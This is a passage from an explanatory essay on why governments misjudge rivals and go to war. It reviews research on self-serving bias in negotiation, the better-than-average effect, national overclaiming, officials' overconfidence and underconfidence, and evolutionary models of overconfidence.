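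A follow-up study, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), shows the size of the bias most clearly. It used the same case with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. All of them knew their side before reading, and half also had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | Read the file only (26 pairs) | Also listed their own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
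|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of rounds | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The students who only read the file disagreed in their predictions by more than two thirds of the actual award. This gap has the same effect as a gap between two governments' estimates of who would win. If both sides care only about money, they can find a deal only while the gap is smaller than the costs they would save by settling. At the first round of bids, a pair could still save $50,000 in combined fees, and that sum fell by $10,000 with each failed round. A pair with a gap of $21,783 therefore had room for a deal in the first three rounds but not in the fourth. The ten pairs that never settled had an average gap of $41,800, and a gap of that size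 leaves room for a deal only in the first round.

These experiments rule out the two main rationalist explanations for disagreement. Neither side had private information about the case, and both knew it. Different priors can't explain the gap, because random assignment gave plaintiffs and defendants the same starting beliefs on average. People weren't just bluffing either, since they earned money or marks for an accurate prediction.

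It is less certain that the students believed what they wished. Someone who is about to argue a case may read for arguments and overlook the rest. The students' predictions showed no systematic bias once they had written down the weaknesses in their own case, and Babcock and colleagues conclude that people neglect such evidence unless they consciously focus on it. A short writing exercise probably would not overcome a deep need to believe. In an earlier experiment, though, merely telling people about the bias did not make them settle more often. They expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

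The effect may also be smaller than the original experiment suggested. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory, participants who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own. Each side's answers were biased in its favour, and this bias was associated with failed negotiations. The negotiators were experienced and had real money at stake, but they could have chosen their comparisons for tactical reasons, and they were not randomly assigned to sides.

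A government differs from a student reading a case file in ways that could strengthen or weaken the bias. Spamann (2024) cites the objection that being a party to a dispute may involve different psychological processes from arguing on someone else's behalf. A president resembles a party, while a diplomat or analyst is perhaps more like an advocate. But advocates seem to be susceptible too, since Stark and Milyavsky report that in earlier research lawyers and law students were on average overconfident when they represented a client.

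Expertise may help more. *Knowledge in International Relations* tested what international relations professors and laypeople knew about American foreign policy, and found that the professors' knowledge was less biased, but still somewhat biased. Nobody has run the Texas experiment with the cabinets of two governments reading the same intelligence, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

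### Telling a wish from an expectation

Jervis calls an error innocent if the people who made it would have corrected it once somebody pointed it out. Officials who quickly accept good contrary evidence probably had no strong need to believe otherwise. Resistance is harder to interpret, because officials who resist may have such a need or may just be very confident in their theory.

If a government's belief changes when its needs change, while the evidence stays the same, an expectation is a poor explanation. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that before the Crimean War, British leaders saw Russia as threatening or accommodating according to what they needed at the time, and that neither Russia's behaviour nor long-held beliefs could account for the shifts.

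Another sign that wishes may have influenced a judgment is that someone's beliefs on separate questions all support the same choice. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought that giving way would be disastrous also thought that the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought a concession bearable expected the Soviets to fight. The harm that a base would do to Finland has little bearing on whether Moscow would go to war for it. Jervis therefore suspects that psychology partly explains the pattern, though the Finns who favoured concessions were probably right on both points. Such a pattern doesn't prove that a wish was involved, because Jervis later argued that people can overlook painful trade-offs out of a habit of thought, without any motive, as well as from a need to avoid a hard choice.

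The main objection to motivated explanations is that scholars usually infer the motive afterwards, from the error. Jervis's account of the British air estimates is open to this objection. He finds a motive for the air force, for the appeasers and for their opponents, but if people with opposite aims all had reason to hold the same belief, a motive could probably be found for almost any belief. They had also all lived through the same raids, and that experience alone might explain the belief. The lack of effort behind the estimates fits either explanation, since people rarely check what they already take for granted. Jervis wrote that too little was known to say when motivated errors occur or how much they matter compared with other causes.

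Another weakness of Lebow's cases is that they are crises in which a challenge went badly. Leaders who were equally desperate but judged the risks correctly may have backed down, which would leave them out of the sample. To do better, a historian would have to identify the need from evidence other than the error, predict which beliefs it should distort, and compare officials who had the same evidence but not the same need.

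The two kinds of error call for different responses. If the Russians misjudged Japan in 1904 because they lacked information, a convincing demonstration of how well Japan had trained its army might have changed their minds, especially if the evidence came all at once. If the Japanese believed in a limited war in 1941 because they couldn't bear to give up China, more figures on American industry might have changed little, and a stronger American threat could have made the belief more attractive. Milder terms might have made it easier for them to face the figures they already had.

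## How overconfident are people and national security officials?

Wishes and fixed expectations can distort a leader's view of a rival, but such errors could be a regular cause of war only if they were common and usually optimistic. The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that they are both. In his view, states are no more rational than people, and people tend to overestimate their own virtue, their control over events and their prospects. Psychologists call these exaggerations positive illusions.

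In most research on positive illusions, people judge themselves, while studies of national security officials mostly measure how sure they are of facts and forecasts. Neither kind of research directly measures whether a government overrates its chances against a rival.

### Most people think they are better than average

*Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) reviewed the early evidence on three illusions. Most people rate themselves above others on many traits and abilities. In one of the studies, students who carried out a group task rated themselves as warmer, friendlier and more assertive than observers rated them. People also overestimate their control over chance events, and think, for example, that they have more influence over dice they throw themselves. They expect their own future to be better than their peers'. People also favour their own group, even when hardly anything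 connects its members.

The first of these illusions, the better-than-average effect, has the most evidence. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 124 articles covering more than 950,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their typical peer. If the differences between the two ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves higher. In one survey of University of Nebraska faculty, 94% thought they were above-average teachers.

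The better-than-average effect is larger for personality traits than for abilities, partly because people can more easily overrate their honesty than their gunnery. Fighting a war is closer to an ability, so the effect may be smaller when people judge how well they would fight. The effect is also larger among European Americans than among East Asians, especially for traits that individualistic cultures value, so it may differ between American and Chinese officials. Journals may also have exaggerated the effect by favouring striking results. Zell and colleagues report little sign of this in their manuscript, but in the published abstract of *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* they note that the problem may be more serious in some parts of the literature.

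Most people can rate themselves above average and be right, although Taylor and Brown wrote that this is logically impossible. If four soldiers hit ten targets each and a fifth hits none, the average is eight, and four of the five are above it. But at most half of a group can be above the median, so Zell and colleagues regard studies that ask people for their percentile as the clearest evidence of bias.

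Some people who rate themselves highly are right. In *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence*, Heck, Simons and Chabris (2018) report two surveys with 2,821 participants, in which more educated people were more likely to hold that belief.

### When most people can reasonably expect to be in the top half

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that most members of a group can think they are probably above the median without anyone reasoning badly.

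Suppose there are 100 new drivers, 50 good and 50 bad, who don't know which kind they are. In the first year, 20 of the bad drivers have an accident and none of the good ones do. The other 80 drivers include all 50 good ones, so each should put his chance of being good at 62.5%. Eighty per cent of drivers now believe, correctly given what they know, that they are probably in the better half. The 20 who crashed know that they are in the worse half. The group's beliefs are right on average, since 62.5% of 80 is 50, the actual number of good drivers.

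Armies that seldom fight could be in the same position. If a weak army usually gets through a decade without anything exposing its weakness, most governments could reasonably think their own army is probably better than the median.

Not every high self-rating can be justified this way. If people say they are more likely than not to be in the top tenth, at most a fifth of them can be reasoning correctly, because each claims at least a 50% chance of a place that only one person in ten can have. Average percentiles are a stricter test, but only if people report the average of all the places they might hold. In the example, drivers without an accident would then put themselves at about the 56th percentile and the others at the 25th, for an overall average of the 50th. But if each driver names the middle of the half he probably belongs to, the answers are the 75th and the 25th percentiles, and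 the average is the 65th. If a survey only asks people where they rank, researchers can't tell which of these they mean.

Benoît and Dubra worked with the psychologist Don Moore on two experiments designed to meet their own objection. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2015), people took easy quizzes and then chose between bets that revealed how confident they were in their placement. They were more confident than a rational population that understood the quizzes could have been. This is evidence of genuine overplacement, at least on easy quizzes, where earlier research also gives reason to expect it. The older surveys remain weak evidence of how common it is.

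### Claims about one's own country

People may overrate their country as well as themselves, which matters because governments have to judge nations. Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. The average answer was 60.8% in Russia, 54.6% in Britain, 29.6% in the United States and 11.3% in Switzerland, the lowest of the 35 (Singal, 2018, *“National narcissism” is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*). The 35 averages add up to more than 1,000% of world history.

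The students' answers are hard to interpret. According to *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, the students could not answer "don't know" and may not have thought of their answers as shares that had to add up to 100%.

Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) addressed the second problem in *Competing national memories of World War II*. They surveyed 1,338 people in eleven countries, eight of which had fought on the Allied side. People in the Allied countries first said what percentage of the victory their own country was responsible for. They then divided 100% among the eight Allies and a ninth category for all other countries.

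| Country | Its citizens' claim when asked only about their own country | Its citizens' claim when dividing 100% among the Allies | Average credit from people in the other ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (Russian respondents) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |
| All eight Allies together | 309% | 191% | 87% |

More than half of the excess over 100% disappeared once people had to give other countries a share too. But misunderstanding the question can't easily explain the remaining 91 percentage points, because each person's second set of answers had to total 100%. Ignorance of the basic facts isn't a good explanation either, since people in most of the countries got about 90% of the questions right in a short quiz on the war, and the Russians, who claimed the largest share, were among those who knew the most.

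The totals prove that the claims are too high taken together, but they don't show which country is wrong, because nobody can calculate the true shares. Roediger and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union lost about 1.1 million soldiers in the Battle of Stalingrad alone, while the United States lost 416,800 in the whole war. People also inflate their country's part in a losing effort. Germans, Italians and Japanese together claimed 140% of the Axis war effort.

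People overclaim even for places they have no reason to be proud of, which national pride doesn't explain. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes experiments in which Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues told people about a fictitious country with 5, 20 or 50 territories and asked how much of its history one territory, Adivigan, was responsible for. With no other information, the natural guess would be an equal share.

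| Number of territories | Equal share | Average estimate for Adivigan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 12% |

The researchers think that people who concentrate on one territory lump the others together and so underestimate them. In another of their experiments, where the country had five territories, people who rated only Adivigan gave it 39%, while people who rated all five gave it 20%. More information made the error worse. When Adivigan was one of 20 territories, people who had read detailed facts about it gave it 36%, while those who had read almost nothing gave it 14%.

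Pride probably also contributes. *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy* (Putnam, Yamashiro and colleagues, 2024) found that, among people from 12 American states, those with a more inflated view of their group credited their home state with more of the nation's history. So did people who were worse with numbers.

Of the two causes, pride should make officials overrate their own country, while attention should make them overrate whatever they know most about. For a general that may be his own army, but for an intelligence analyst it may be the rival's. A ministry that employs hundreds of specialists on one foreign power could exaggerate that power's importance for the same reason that people exaggerated Adivigan's.

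People don't always exaggerate their own country's merits, and the merits they exaggerate aren't always military. *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”* describes how the Chinese public admired the West after 1978 and sometimes overestimated its prosperity. More recently, much of the public has significantly overestimated China's power, influence and popularity, partly because of China's rise and partly because of propaganda. In *Social representations of Canadian history*, Canadians glorified their country's record on things like accepting refugees, rather than its performance in war.

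### Confidence and attack in a wargame

Unlike these surveys, *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues, had participants decide whether to fight. About 200 volunteers each played the leader of a country in a dispute with another over newly discovered diamonds, and could negotiate or go to war. Before the game, each player predicted their final rank among 200 players, with 1 as the best.

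On average, the 200 players predicted that they would rank better than 100.5, which is what their actual ranks must average, so as a group they were overconfident. Players who predicted better ranks for themselves were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

The researchers also measured testosterone, which some scientists had proposed as a cause of overconfidence. Players with more testosterone tended to have higher expectations. But men have much more testosterone than women, and the relationship disappeared within each sex. Some other difference between the sexes, such as experience with computer games, could therefore explain the result.

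Benoît and Dubra's argument applies to these predictions, since a player who named his most likely rank could have been reasoning well. But the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. This looks more like a real error, because if their high expectations had reflected good information, they should have finished higher.

It is less clear that confidence caused the attacks. The researchers didn't assign players to be confident or doubtful, and an aggressive person might both expect to win and enjoy attacking. Establishing the cause would require changing some players' expectations at random, for example with false feedback from a practice round, and checking whether those players attacked more. The volunteers also faced none of the consequences that might make a real leader hesitate or feel a desperate need to believe in victory.

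### What officials think they know

The best evidence on officials is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. From 2015 to 2023, he surveyed 1,894 people at four military colleges, run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Nearly three quarters were serving military personnel and the rest were civilians. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results don't depend on a few people who were especially keen to participate.

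Each official saw 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups were overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than their judgments about current facts.

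The Brier score, the average squared error of a probability estimate, shows how much this overconfidence reduces accuracy. An official who says a statement has a 90% chance of being true scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true 57% of the time, the average score is 0.354. Answering 50% every time would score 0.250, and even picking probabilities at random would average 0.335. The officials averaged 0.280 across all their numerical answers, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time.

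The officials did have some knowledge, since statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out its benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less extreme.

Some officials answered in the verbal terms that American intelligence agencies use, rather than in percentages. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32% were false, so unfamiliarity with percentages doesn't explain the officials' overconfidence. Ordinary people recruited online took the same survey as one class at the US National War College and were about as overconfident as the officials.

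The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and a survey of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, were only moderately overconfident. Events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials' statements. But the volunteers answered different questions and had more opportunity to research them, so the comparison doesn't show that officials have worse judgment.

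Friedman also found that people leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Since both can't be true, the two average estimates should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. Officials may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. They may also just tend to agree with survey statements, as people often do.

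### Intelligence forecasts that were too cautious

Government intelligence analysts can instead be underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later checked the outcomes.

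The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. They were also underconfident. When they gave an event a 75% chance, for example, 90% would have been a better estimate. The researchers left out forecasts that were too vague to check or had no number attached, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. But the average score stayed below 0.100 when the researchers added either group back with middling values.

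The Canadian government's readers would thus have been misled in the opposite direction from someone who trusted the officials in Friedman's survey. This is partly because, as a Policy Options article on the Canadian study notes, it is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time, and someone who is right 94% of the time has little room to be too sure.

Easy questions don't fully explain the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual pattern, and on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts. The 2,013 that could be scored were again accurate and underconfident, and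 easy topics did not seem to be the main reason.

Training may add to analysts' caution. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* notes that intelligence agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but virtually ignore underconfidence. Analysts who were already too cautious might respond to these warnings by hedging even more.

American results are mixed. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. Miller found that these judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman also cites Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who found that 99 American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

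Stastny and Lehner's result is less certain than the Canadian ones because readers had to infer the probabilities from the reports. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, those inferred probabilities closely tracked the readers' own opinions, so the study may have scored the readers' views as much as the intelligence agencies'.

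Review by managers may not be the reason the Canadian analysts were more cautious than Friedman's officials, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, they had time to consult colleagues, and their own reports determined which events they forecast. To isolate the effect of review, researchers would need to compare the same analysts' estimates on the same questions before and after their managers saw them.

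Quick intuitions still matter because leaders sometimes act on them. Friedman cites senior officials under George W. Bush, who assumed American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after the invasion and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks.

### From certainty about facts to confidence in victory

The officials Friedman studied showed overprecision, meaning they were too certain of their judgments. This differs from favouring one's own country, because overprecision can make a government too certain of defeat as well as of victory. If two governments agree that one of them is stronger, overprecision may push both estimates the same way and leave no disagreement.

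Overconfidence can turn a small disagreement about who would win a war into one that rules out a settlement, even if neither government is vain. Suppose private information leads each of two governments to think it is more likely to win, and the evidence justifies an estimate of 57% in each case. Their estimates of one side's chance are then 14 percentage points apart. If war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of what they are disputing, there is still room for a settlement. But if each government treats its 57% as 90%, as the officials in the survey did on average, the estimates are 80 points apart and no settlement satisfies both.

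The lean towards "true" would have a smaller effect, and its direction would depend on the question. Suppose two evenly matched countries each ask their staff how likely their own side is to win. If the staffs lean as far as Friedman's officials did, each might say 55%. That is mutual optimism, but at the same costs of war it still leaves room for a deal. If they were asked how likely the enemy is to win, the same lean would make both sides pessimistic. If they were asked whether a rival is secretly building a weapon, the lean could lead them to exaggerate the threat. Friedman suggests that a single habit of mind may contribute to both mutual optimism and threat inflation.

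The wargame comes closer to measuring whether people favour their own side, because the players predicted their own results. But they were volunteers comparing themselves with strangers, whereas a general staff has files on a particular enemy and can learn from its own exercises and past wars. The surveys of national memory concern whole countries, but they ask about credit for past events and mostly compare allies with one another.

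Experts can be badly overoptimistic about their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared the predictions of researchers who led medical trials with the results. On average, the researchers gave their trials a 59.6% chance of achieving the main scientific result and a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but only 43.3% achieved the result and 13.4% finished on time. Selection could explain some of this overoptimism, since researchers tend to run the trials that look most promising to them.

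A similar test for governments would ask officials how likely their own country's operations and comparable operations by other countries are to succeed, and then score both sets of estimates. Officials should make similar errors in both sets if they are merely overprecise, but overestimate their own country's chances by more if they favour their own side. Friedman's survey did not make this comparison, and the Canadian analysts were forecasting events in the Middle East and Africa, so they were judging foreign governments and armies.

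## Why would overconfidence persist if it is costly?

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) uses a mathematical model to explain why people might keep overrating their strength, even though losing the fights they start should teach them better or leave them worse off than people who judge themselves accurately. If people can't judge their rivals exactly, and the prize is large compared with the harm from fighting, those who overrate themselves can end up with more than those who don't.

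### How a false belief can pay

In the model, two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

Each rival makes a claim if it thinks it is the stronger. But it always misjudges the other's strength by an amount ε, and is equally likely to put it too high or too low. It may also misjudge its own strength by a fixed amount k, which is positive if it is overconfident and negative if it is underconfident. A therefore claims the resource when

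A's strength + k > B's strength + v, where v is either +ε or −ε

A is bold if k = ε and cautious if k = −ε. If the difference in strength is greater than 2ε, A behaves the same either way. If it is smaller, four situations are equally likely.

| A's real position | A's error about B | Bold A | Cautious A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly stronger | Underrates B | claims | claims |
| Slightly stronger | Overrates B | claims | gives way |
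| Slightly weaker | Underrates B | claims | gives way |
| Slightly weaker | Overrates B | gives way | gives way |

When the bold A overrates B, its overconfidence cancels out the error, so it never gives up a prize it could win. When it underrates B, the two errors add up and it challenges a stronger rival. The cautious A never starts a fight it will lose, but it sometimes gives way to a weaker rival.

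Boldness thus leads to two additional claims, in the second and third rows. Suppose B is bold too. In the second row B is weaker and makes a claim half the time, so A's claim earns it r − c/2 on average. In the third row B is stronger and always makes a claim, so A loses c. Together the two claims are worth

(r − c/2) − c = r − 3c/2

This is positive if r/c > 3/2. Johnson and Fowler prove that above this ratio, every other level of confidence, including an accurate one, does worse in a bold population. If successful types multiply or others copy them, everyone ends up overconfident.

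A cautious B is easier to exploit. B never makes a claim when it is weaker, so A gains r in the second row. When B is stronger, it makes a claim only half the time, so A gains (r − c)/2 on average in the third row. A's total gain is 3r/2 − c/2, which is positive if r/c > 1/3.

| Prize and cost | Value of the two extra claims against a bold rival | Value against a cautious rival | Resulting population |
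|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2, c = 1 | +0.5 | +2.5 | all bold |
| r = 1, c = 1 | −0.5 | +1 | two thirds bold, one third cautious |
| r = 1, c = 4 | −5 | −0.5 | all cautious |

Between the two thresholds, boldness is an advantage against cautious rivals but not against bold ones, so a mix of bold and cautious types can persist. A population whose members judge themselves accurately can also survive in this range, but only if their errors about rivals are small. Below 1/3, an underconfident population is stable.

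Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors of varying size, drawn from a bell curve. Overconfidence then won out even when the prize was worth less than the cost of a fight, as long as the ratio of the two (r/c) was above about 0.7. If winners bore only a fifth of the costs that losers did, the threshold fell to about 0.45. Larger errors about rivals favoured a larger bias, so they expect overconfidence to be especially common with untested enemies and new technologies, provided the prize is large enough.

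The result depends heavily on the model's rule for making claims. The rivals consider only who is stronger and ignore the stakes, and overconfidence makes up for that omission. Someone who judged his own strength accurately and also weighed the value of the resource, r, against the cost of conflict, c, might challenge a rival who seemed slightly stronger because the possible gain justified the risk. Johnson and Fowler show that this calculation could lead to the same choices, and suggest that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it is simpler. A government has staff who can do the calculation, so it has less need of overconfidence. It can also usually divide what is in dispute, which the rivals in the model cannot do.

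### Overconfident states on a simulated map

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated a map of 900 provinces divided among 50 states. Each state had a confidence factor, α, and multiplied its own resources by α when it compared itself with its neighbours. A state with an α of 2 therefore thought it was twice as strong as it really was. The median α at the start was 1, meaning that a state judged its own strength accurately. Every state saw its neighbours' true strength, so no state could win by bluffing.

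In each round, a state collected resources from its provinces and estimated its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacked the neighbour it thought it was most likely to beat, if it put that chance above 50%. The outcome depended on each side's actual resources and some luck, and the winner took a province.

Overconfident states came to dominate even though they fought extra wars, all against stronger opponents. The researchers tried 162 combinations of settings, such as the size of the map and how much resources affected the outcome. In every one, the median confidence factor at the end was above 1. It ranged from 1.05 to 3.09 and averaged 1.6, which means overrating one's resources by about 60%. States with extremely high confidence did badly.

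One reason is the "lottery effect". Suppose 100 overconfident states each fight three wars, with a 40% chance of winning each. Only about six will win all three, but those six expand, gain resources and become harder to beat. Many of the others are destroyed. The survivors are overconfident, even though a government that wanted its country to survive would not necessarily choose overconfidence.

Overconfident states in the model also gained from attacking the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forced it to divide its forces. Weak states could not form defensive alliances, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that allowing them to do so could reduce the advantage of overconfidence. Real states do form such alliances, as they did against Germany in the Second World War.

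The advantage of overconfidence also depended on the odds states required before attacking, and here too a false belief helped by offsetting a poor decision rule. If states required much better than even odds, those that judged their odds accurately passed up wars they would probably have won, and overconfidence corrected for this. If states were willing to attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states did better.

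In most of the simulations, the only loss from fighting was the province that the loser gave up. When the researchers made war destroy resources on both sides, the surviving states were less confident the more resources it destroyed. The researchers don't claim that overconfidence still benefits states, since modern wars are more expensive and other states tolerate conquest less.

### Convincing bluffs and confident leaders

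Overconfidence may also help people bluff, which neither model includes. The biologist Robert Trivers argues that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes he will win doesn't have to pretend to be confident and risk giving himself away. George W. Bush made a similar point about confidence in 2006: "You can't fake it. You have to believe it."

As Fearon describes, a weak government has an incentive to talk like a strong one, and self-deception would help its leader do so convincingly. But rivals who know that leaders tend to overrate themselves have reason to discount even sincere confidence, since it shows only what a leader believes. A leader who believes his own bluff is also less likely to back down when a rival calls it.

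*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) suggests that overconfidence worked better in the small fights of human prehistory than in modern war. A confident fighter could intimidate opponents face to face and persuade undecided onlookers to join him. A modern leader commands a mass army from a distance, so he may have the same confidence without getting those benefits. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a trait that was useful in one environment becomes harmful in another.

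Confidence may still help people become leaders. *Fortune Favours the Bold* lists winning elections as one possible benefit of confidence, though the simulation did not test this. Even a modest preference for confident people could have a large effect over several promotions. Suppose half of all candidates are overconfident and an overconfident candidate is twice as likely to be promoted each time. After three promotions, eight in nine of the remaining candidates will be overconfident.

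Friedman's survey provides little sign of such selection, since the one class of officials he compared with ordinary people was about as overconfident as the ordinary people were. But he didn't ask the officials to rate their own side, and they had not won elections.

### Crossing the Rubicon

States often fear their rivals in peacetime and then go to war expecting to win. A fixed trait of overconfidence would not explain this shift, because leaders would be as optimistic in quiet times as on the eve of war. In *The Rubicon Theory of War*, Johnson and Tierney (2011) attribute it to a change in how people think once they have made a decision. The name refers to Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon river in 49 BC, which committed him to civil war.

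Before making a decision, people weigh the options fairly impartially, in what psychologists call a deliberative mindset. Afterwards they tend to switch to an implemental mindset, in which they focus on carrying out the decision. They become less open to contrary information and more optimistic about their control over events and their chances of success. Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders make this switch when they come to believe war is imminent, even if they have not yet formally decided to fight.

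Rising confidence on both sides could remove room for a settlement without any change in the facts. Suppose two governments agree that each has a 50% chance of winning a disputed territory in a war, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them between 40% and 60%. If each then becomes 15 percentage points more optimistic, each will demand at least 55%, and no division can satisfy both.

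The theory also complicates the evidence that confidence causes aggression. In the *Dead Certain* experiment, Johnson and colleagues asked 130 men, mostly students, to act as the US president in three imaginary crises: a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. In each, they could make a concession, negotiate or use force. Those who were more confident that their choices would succeed tended to choose more aggressive ones. But they rated their confidence after choosing, so choosing force may have made them confident, rather than the reverse. The crises were also imaginary, so nobody could tell whether the men were overconfident.

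To test the theory on a real war, historians would need the leaders' private estimates of their chances of winning from before and after they came to see war as imminent, and that moment is hard to date. A rise in those estimates would be good evidence if no new intelligence had arrived and the leaders had already settled on a plan, since picking the most promising plan can itself produce overoptimism.

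### Can overconfidence help a state?

Johnson went further in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020), arguing that biases like overconfidence can help states by increasing ambition and persistence and deterring rivals. His main example is George Washington, who kept fighting the British even though his army lost most of its battles. According to Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?*, Johnson credits Washington's great confidence with turning the war around, notably in his raid across the Delaware. Johnson also quotes the historian Joseph Ellis, who thinks the British commander could probably have ended the revolution in November 1776 with more aggressive tactics.

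In Johnson and Fowler's model, too, a bold claimant can sometimes take the prize from a stronger rival who is too cautious to claim it. But the British were also overconfident. *Leveraging evolved instincts* (Blumstein 2021), a largely admiring review of the book, reports Johnson's answer that British leaders dismissed the Americans and failed to press their advantage, while their commanders in the field lacked confidence. If overconfidence can explain both Washington's victory and Britain's defeat, the war is weak evidence that it helps. Washington may also have judged the odds accurately and thought independence was worth a long shot, just as Japan's leaders thought war with Russia was worth one in 1904.

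Johnson applies the argument to the United States and China. He thinks overconfidence could do the United States more good than harm, although he accepts that it would normally seem dangerous when a rising power challenges an established one. His reason is that a timid government might give up its position to avoid conflict, as he believes Chamberlain did in the 1930s.

The evolutionary part of the case is hard to test. Nobody knows what prehistoric people gained and lost by fighting, and Johnson and Fowler's model can produce overconfidence, underconfidence or accuracy depending on the ratio of gains to losses. Widespread overconfidence therefore fits the model but doesn't confirm it. The model also concerns beliefs about relative strength, so it doesn't explain why officials are too certain about facts. An experiment could test the model more directly by varying how much people can gain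 and lose by fighting, and checking whether their confidence changes as predicted.

Overconfidence also varies between cultures, and Ethical Systems objects that much of the research Johnson cites studied North Americans and Western Europeans. This is a bigger problem for the idea of a universal instinct than for Johnson and Fowler's model, because they accept that people may acquire overconfidence by learning or imitation.

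Even if people evolved to be overconfident, their governments need not be. Advisers, budgets and military staffs may restrain a leader's optimism or reinforce it. The simulation leaves out these influences and gives each state a single level of confidence, which new states inherit when they break away. Real governments change leaders, and few modern states disappear through conquest, so selection among states is probably too slow to explain how they behave now.

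Even in the models, overconfidence is a disadvantage when war is very costly. Suppose a nuclear war would cost each side ten times the value of the prize. In Johnson and Fowler's model, a bold side's two extra claims would then lose it 3.5 times the value of the prize against a cautious rival, and 14 times against a bold one. Johnson and colleagues point out that leaders often enjoy the gains of war while escaping its costs, so overconfidence could persist among them even when it harms their countries, though they could not count on escaping a nuclear war.

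## How have governments with good intelligence misjudged a rival's strength?

In late 2021, American and British intelligence agencies found out that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and their governments said so publicly. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe the invasion as a unique case study in the use of such warnings. Despite excellent intelligence on Russia's plans, some of the officials who correctly expected the invasion misjudged how well the Russian army would carry it out, and thought Kyiv would fall within days.

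A government's agencies usually know things that its leader doesn't, and their knowledge could correct his optimism or calm his fears. But errors can enter when officials collect the information, interpret it and pass it up through several ranks, and when the leader decides whether to believe it.

### From the first report to the leader's desk

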